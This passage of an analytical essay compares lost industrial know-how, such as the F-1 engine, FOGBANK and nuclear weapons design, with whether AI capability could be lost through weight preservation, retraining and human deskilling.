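On balance, the second reading explains the original decision better, but both can be true. NASA stopped production to save money, then lost the ability because nobody was using it. Restarting production became expensive, which gave NASA a reason to choose something else. The Space Review suggested in 2006 that the high cost of a restart might explain why the F-1 was missing from the Moon plans of that time. Losing the ability to build something can therefore influence a later choice without anyone hiding anything.

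### FOGBANK

Most of this ambiguity disappears when the customer insists on the old product, as in a case Burja uses in *Great Founder Theory*. FOGBANK is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it from 1975 to 1989, and the government then shut down the production facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, decided to refurbish the W76 and found that it could not make more FOGBANK. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with production experience had retired or left.

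The agency foresaw the danger. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, NNSA planned to build a new facility early enough to relearn the process, practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. It did none of the three properly. The new facility was late, and the first batches had problems that nobody could explain.

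Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, later published an account of the cause. One of the raw materials had originally contained an impurity that was essential to FOGBANK, and the modern cleaning process removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told an apprentice. Similarly, nobody had noticed that Bessemer's process depended on the low phosphorus content of his own iron. Once chemists identified the impurity in FOGBANK, they could control it, and the new material was probably better understood than the old.

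The auditors found that the production problems cost $69 million to address and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year. NNSA spent another $23 million on the substitute. Some popular accounts say that recovering FOGBANK took five years and others say ten, apparently because they start counting at different points. About eight years passed between the decision to refurbish in 2000 and a usable product in 2008, but NNSA spent part of that time planning and building rather than trying to make the material.

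FOGBANK shows that a rich and highly motivated institution can lose the ability to make something within about a decade, but also that the loss can be temporary. NNSA still had old warheads to examine, some records and competent chemists, and it solved the problem for much less than the price of one SLS rocket.

The substitute shows how a claimed change of purpose could hide a lost ability. If it had worked sooner, NNSA might have adopted it and announced an improved design, and outsiders might never have learned that the agency had been unable to make the original. So Burja's suspicion of such announcements is reasonable, even if NASA's choice of rocket is a poor example.

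One unnoticed impurity caused years of trouble in the warhead case, but that difficulty doesn't simply scale up to the Saturn V's roughly three million parts, because weapons designers have stronger reasons than rocket engineers to copy an old material exactly. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so its designers cannot try a new material in a warhead and see what happens. Rocket engineers can change a part and fire the engine the next week. They might well discover several hidden conditions that the F-1 depended on, as the original team presumably did, but they could also design around them.

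### Knowledge held by groups

Janet Vertesi, a sociologist who studies NASA's science teams, thinks the agency did forget how to reach the Moon. In a May 2025 interview with The Planetary Society, she says people carried what they had learned from one Apollo mission to later ones, then left when the budget fell by two-thirds. NASA may have hoped that the private sector would preserve their knowledge, but a team's joint know-how is lost when the team breaks up. Vertesi calls this "tacit un-invention", in which a technology stops being possible because the group that could practise it no longer exists.

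The engine work supports a weaker version of this. Marshall's young engineers had never worked with the F-1, but they got a piece of it running using drawings, old hardware and modern instruments. They needed practice to become a team that could work on kerosene engines, but they did not have to recreate the Apollo team. FOGBANK fits less well, because the original group didn't know the decisive fact either. Keeping the old staff would have helped mainly if they had also kept the line running with the same raw material, or had noticed as soon as a cleaner batch failed.

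Vertesi's more practical concern was the present workforce. By April 2025 NASA had lost nearly 5 percent of its staff through voluntary buyouts, which left it with the fewest civil servants since about 1960. Vertesi warned that people pass on some knowledge only by chance, such as when an older colleague mentions over lunch how somebody fixed a fault 25 years ago. Buyouts tend to attract people close to retirement, who know the most stories like this. In July 2025 NASA said about 3,900 employees, roughly a fifth of the workforce, had accepted offers to leave, and that it expected to have about 14,000 left.

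NASA has since changed direction. Isaacman's February 2026 plan includes a larger civil workforce, according to Payload, and jatan.space's *Everything you should know and track about NASA’s Apollo-style Artemis rejig* reports that NASA wants to hire most of its thousands of related contractors as its own employees. That would address a weakness of the Saturn programme, whose contractors held much of the know-how, but it would not bring back the people who left in 2025. Most of the contractors NASA hopes to hire also already work on its programmes, so the number of people who know how to do the work may grow much less than NASA's payroll.

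## Can AI capability be lost in the same way?

The assumption that AI capability only accumulates combines three claims: that a trained model stays usable, that someone can always train an equally capable one again, and that the best available model keeps improving. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. NASA still had usable Saturn Vs after it lost the means to build more, and its current Moon rocket lifts less than the Saturn V did.

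Burja's theory covers institutions of every kind, and he discussed on the podcast Clearer Thinking why people feel that progress is inevitable when nearly all past civilisations have collapsed. But the comparison between an AI model and the Saturn V is an inference from his theory, not his own argument. Other writers make a narrower comparison, about the people who use AI. The essayist Charles Hugh Smith connects Burja's ideas with the worry that junior staff will miss their training if AI writes the reports they used to learn from. An essay on techtrenches.dev compares the loss of manufacturing skills to what its writer sees happening in software engineering.

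### Does a trained model stay usable?

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in an ordinary computer file. Unlike an apprentice copying a master, a computer copies the file exactly, and a quick calculation called a checksum confirms that no digit has changed.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home. A single large hard drive can hold it. If Moonshot closed, the model would still exist wherever someone had kept a copy.

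Public copies would also preserve most of what the best models can do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major public model's score on a common index and looked up when a commercially available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon Ergo, the best American model with public weights, was 177 days behind. So if every closed model vanished, the public would fall back by about three months, at least on the abilities the index measures. Companies' unreleased models would be a further loss.

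Running the file is harder than storing it. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed weights alone would fill 18 of them. A large ordinary server could hold the weights in memory and run the model at perhaps a few words a second. That is enough for a laboratory to preserve the capability, but not to serve millions of people. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot could spread the previous model, Kimi K3, far beyond its own computing infrastructure by giving away the weights.

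When a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders lose access to it even if the weights are safe. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* says the company retires old models because the cost of offering them rises roughly in line with their number. In November 2025, Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as it exists, it would keep the weights of every model it had released or used heavily internally. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, though *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* doesn't promise the same for other models. The promise to keep weights protects them from neglect while the company is healthy, but not from the company's own failure, which is mostly what Burja's theory is about.

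Weights also need software that can run them, and that software depends on other software that changes. In *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant suggests restarting old models from time to time to reassure the models. This would also be good engineering, because a yearly restart would reveal a missing component while somebody could still replace it. Carpenters rebuild the shrine at Ise for much the same reason. Even a model that runs perfectly will become less useful as the world changes, so a programmer in 2036 may have little use for a model whose training data ended in 2026.

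### Could someone train its equal again?

Having a model's weights is like having an engine in storage. Anyone can copy the weights for almost nothing, but they don't give the owner the means to design and make a new model. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 a great deal of extra training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes tasks from hundreds of fields, isolated computer environments in which the model could practise, a system for scheduling the attempts and another for checking the quality of the tasks. Like the Saturn contractors' jigs, these are tools for making the product, and they don't come with the weights.

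Moonshot has published some of its methods, including one that changes how a model's layers pass information to each other. In the company's experiments, this method matched the usual design with 20 percent less computing, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. A rival can copy the method from the description, but it is harder to learn from a paper what an experienced team does when a training run goes wrong.

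Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, gives an unusually clear example. On about 20 occasions during training, the model's error suddenly jumped. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy saved about 100 steps before the jump, skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data and resumed training. When they fed the same batches to a different saved copy, the error did not jump, which suggested that the data alone was not to blame. They had not seen the jumps in their smaller models. The remedy worked, but the engineers could not fully explain the problem, and a team encounters it only after spending a great deal of money.

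But Google wrote the remedy down. Meta went further the same year and published the logbook of a two-month training run, in which hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Much of the know-how in AI training therefore seems tacit only in the weaker sense that nobody has recorded it yet. Leading companies now publish far less about their training, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding its know-how or is unable to explain it. A good deal of it is probably withheld, which makes it proprietary dark matter in Burja's terms.

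Employees who leave also take proprietary knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral in April 2023, and it released a competitive small model that September. Moonshot reached the level of the leading American companies with "far, far fewer resources", in the words of Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. Only Rocketdyne made the F-1, but several companies in at least two countries can train a model near the frontier, so the capability would survive the loss of any one of them.

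Chip production is much more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, each with more than 100,000 parts. When TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it had the designs, the machines and plenty of money. But in 2023 it postponed production by about a year, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan. When Intel opened a new chip factory, it copied an existing one down to details that seemed irrelevant, because nobody could be sure which of them mattered. Copying everything helps guard against the kind of hidden condition that held up FOGBANK. The chip supply is the part of AI that most resembles the Saturn V, which depended on thousands of suppliers and unrecorded tricks.

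### Could a technology be uninvented?

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in the *American Journal of Sociology* that even nuclear weapons might be lost in this way. They published a short version in a newspaper as *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* They argued that designers needed tacit knowledge as well as physics, so the bomb might be uninvented even though the physics was public. Most people had assumed that this was impossible. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot effectively store or pass on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files.

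Part of their evidence was how long later countries took to build the bomb. If written knowledge were enough, those countries should have been much faster than the first. Los Alamos took 27 months from its opening to the first test in July 1945. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of the design that year but did not test a copy until August 1949. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, needed more than five years. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries spent much of the time producing plutonium, which is a poor measure of their designers' skill.

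MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with American weapons designers are better evidence. The designers said that their computer simulations left out a lot, and that new designers had to work beside experienced ones for years, with tests to correct their predictions, before anyone trusted their judgement. If designing and testing stopped for long enough, the last people with that judgement would die, and a later government would have to reinvent the bomb. It might succeed, but not quickly. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, similarly warns that relearning weapons design after a long absence can be "terribly hard", in a paper quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*.

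An American experiment in the 1960s suggests, by contrast, that capable people can recover the principles of weapon design without a master to teach them. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified material. They produced a credible design in under three years, although Livermore's own experts told them how their experiments would turn out. Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment didn't test whether they could also recover the machining, casting and other work of manufacture.

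The argument hardly applies to existing AI models whose weights, papers and code are public. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge assumes that knowledge nobody can put into words cannot be stored. Model weights are a counterexample. No engineer can write out how Kimi K3.1 Pro recognises a badly designed program, but the skill is stored in a file that anyone can copy. A stored bomb, by contrast, does not help someone make another one.

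The skill of training new models could lapse, as nuclear weapons design could, but it would be easier to recover. A researcher can train a small model in an afternoon and see the result, while a nuclear test can break a treaty and be detected by neighbouring countries. Surviving models could help to write the training software, and developers can use an old model's answers to train a new one. These methods would not replace experience with very large, expensive training runs, where some behaviour appears for the first time, as it did with PaLM. A team that had only trained small models would have to learn about that behaviour through its own failed runs.

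Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament last, along with dismantling the materials, institutions and shared beliefs that hold a weapons complex together. The equivalent for AI would include the chip factories, the data centres and the investors' willingness to pay for them. Without these, the training of large models would stop long before everyone who understood the papers had died.

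### Will the best available model keep improving?

As long as somebody can run a saved copy, the best available model can't get much worse. But improving it takes research, and AI is doing more and more of that work. According to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), which cites the company's stock-market filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it. It is unclear from the filing whether a "contribution" is a line or a whole set of changes, so the figure doesn't show how much code people still write. Anthropic also uses Claude for experiments, training data and safety audits. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company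 believes it would lose to its rivals if its models did not help build their successors. A company under that pressure is unlikely to keep its engineers writing code by hand just for practice.

Reviewing code is a skill too, but people have usually learned it by writing code. *The Fogbank Problem* (2026), a blog post about AI coding tools, points out that people don't notice this kind of gap until someone needs the missing skill. Until then, the engineers would pass every ordinary check, much like the apprentices in Burja's workshop.

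The best-known measurement comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

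The most obvious explanation is that doctors became less watchful once they were used to the machine, but other explanations are possible because the study had no comparison group of centres that never got AI. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations including those done with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Since this sort of AI normally raises detection, something else, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed. Three months is too short to distinguish a lost skill from a lapse of attention that would end after a week without the machine.

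Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar have modelled how such losses might spread through a society. In their model, summarised in MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), people who make the effort to learn something help themselves and also add to what everyone knows. Good advice from AI removes much of the reason to make that effort. Decisions improve at first, but the shared stock of knowledge shrinks, and below a tipping point it collapses. The model's remedy is a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild the stock, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. The mechanism is plausible, but the model is theoretical and can't show how near the tipping point is. The risk of collapse also depends heavily on whether new shared knowledge has to come from people.

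Mathematics supplies some evidence that it doesn't. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Few people ever understood the whole proof, and most of those still living were near or past retirement. Some had spent decades writing a shorter version for their successors. The proof was a good candidate for a dead tradition, because mathematicians could have kept citing the theorem after nobody was able to prove it again.

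In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The Lean proof departs from the published arguments in 34 noteworthy places. The most serious departure concerns the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is true but whose published proof was wrong (Cook, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, 2026). *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) uses a different argument to avoid the faulty one. The project also produced a new result in group theory. Axiom consulted several of the experts whose work the proof rests on, which it could not have done a generation later.

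The theorem no longer depends on anyone's memory. The understanding may not be as safe, because nobody is going to read 43 million lines. A student who wants to know why the proof works still needs a teacher or a good book, although AI may help with both. Proofs are also unusually easy to preserve, because mathematicians can in principle write one out in full and a computer can check whether anything is missing. It may be impossible to put a welder's skill into words, and the only way to check it is to inspect the weld. AI could perhaps preserve some of that skill by learning from recordings of welders at work, but somebody would have to make the recordings first. Rocketdyne's interviewers taped only what the F-1's builders could describe.

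If people forget how to do AI research, AI may keep improving anyway, because the models would do the research. But people would lose the ability to notice when the research had gone wrong, and to resume it themselves if the models were unavailable.

### If a leading AI company closed tomorrow

Suppose that a company with closed models fails, that nobody buys it whole and that its rivals carry on. The result would probably look something like this:

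| | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Intact, if someone pays for storage and still has the encryption keys | Usable only if someone has kept copying the files and updating the software |
| Code | Readable, but written for computer clusters that now belong to others | Mostly of historical interest |
| Data | Web text is available elsewhere; licences have lapsed; custom training tasks sit in an archive | Newer data has replaced most of it |
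| Staff | At rivals and start-ups, in new teams | General skill is common; few remember why the company made particular choices |
| Suppliers | Serving the rivals | Healthy, if the rivals kept ordering |

The weights would be cheap to store and valuable to a competitor, so creditors would have a strong reason to preserve them. Secrecy is a bigger danger to the weights than decay, because a company that guards them well keeps few copies, and an encrypted copy can't be recovered if the keys are lost. If a model wrote most of the company's code, a buyer who got the code without the model would have millions of lines that few people had ever understood.

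The staff would fare much better than the Saturn engineers did. When NASA stopped ordering Moon rockets, no other American customer wanted one, and the teams moved on to other work. AI researchers would be doing the same job at another company nearby within weeks. Their old team's shared habits would be lost, as Vertesi would expect, but this would have little effect on the industry.

Suppliers would survive the loss of one customer, even a very large one. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, according to Mowshowitz, and in today's market other companies would want much of that capacity. If all the leading companies cut their orders at once, perhaps after a financial crash, nobody would buy the spare capacity. Chipmakers would close production lines and lay off the people who knew how to run them. The existing models would still work, but the chips they run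 on would gradually wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 200 times in 54 days, a rate of roughly one fault a year for every twelve chips. After ten years the weights would be unchanged, but anyone who wanted to train a better model would first have to relearn how to make the chips.
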